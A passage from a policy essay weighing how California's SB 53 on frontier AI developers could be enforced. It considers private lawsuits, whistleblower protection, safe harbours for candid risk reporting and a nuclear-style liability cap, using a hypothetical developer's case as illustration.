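A private right of action would let people other than the attorney general enforce SB 53, which would help if his office lacked the staff or political will to sue. But private plaintiffs might also pursue weak cases, because a company will often pay a modest settlement to avoid years of legal costs. California has seen this with Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Private parties can sue over a missing warning after giving 60 days' notice, and they keep a quarter of any penalty. Many businesses now post warnings they may not need because posting a sign costs less than defending a lawsuit.

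A narrower right to sue could avoid much of that. The legislature could let private groups ask a court to order a developer to follow its framework, but not to award money, and only if the attorney general had declined to act. It could also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and outside evaluators, which would make violations easier to detect without creating a new kind of lawsuit.

Legislators could create a safe harbour from some lawsuits for companies that report candidly. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally don't penalise a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run programme within 10 days. This helps the regulators learn about dangerous mistakes that caused no accident. There is also some evidence from securities law. According to a 2022 paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, companies that had avoided risk warnings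 made more forward-looking statements after the SEC required the warnings, because their managers felt safer from lawsuits.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a larger bargain, modeled on nuclear power, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and a cap on liability would encourage them to take part. The cap might attract companies that would otherwise resist inspection, but victims of a very large accident would not be fully compensated unless the government paid the rest.

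A safe harbour could also protect too much. If a developer could publish a frank account of a serious danger, release the model anyway and keep the report out of court, injured people would lose some of their best evidence. The protection should cover honest estimates that turn out to be wrong, but not the decision to release the model. Northgate could then publish its threshold result and its best guess about the remaining risk without fear of being sued for deception over the guess. The families of the people killed at the railway station could still use both to show that it should have run the test.
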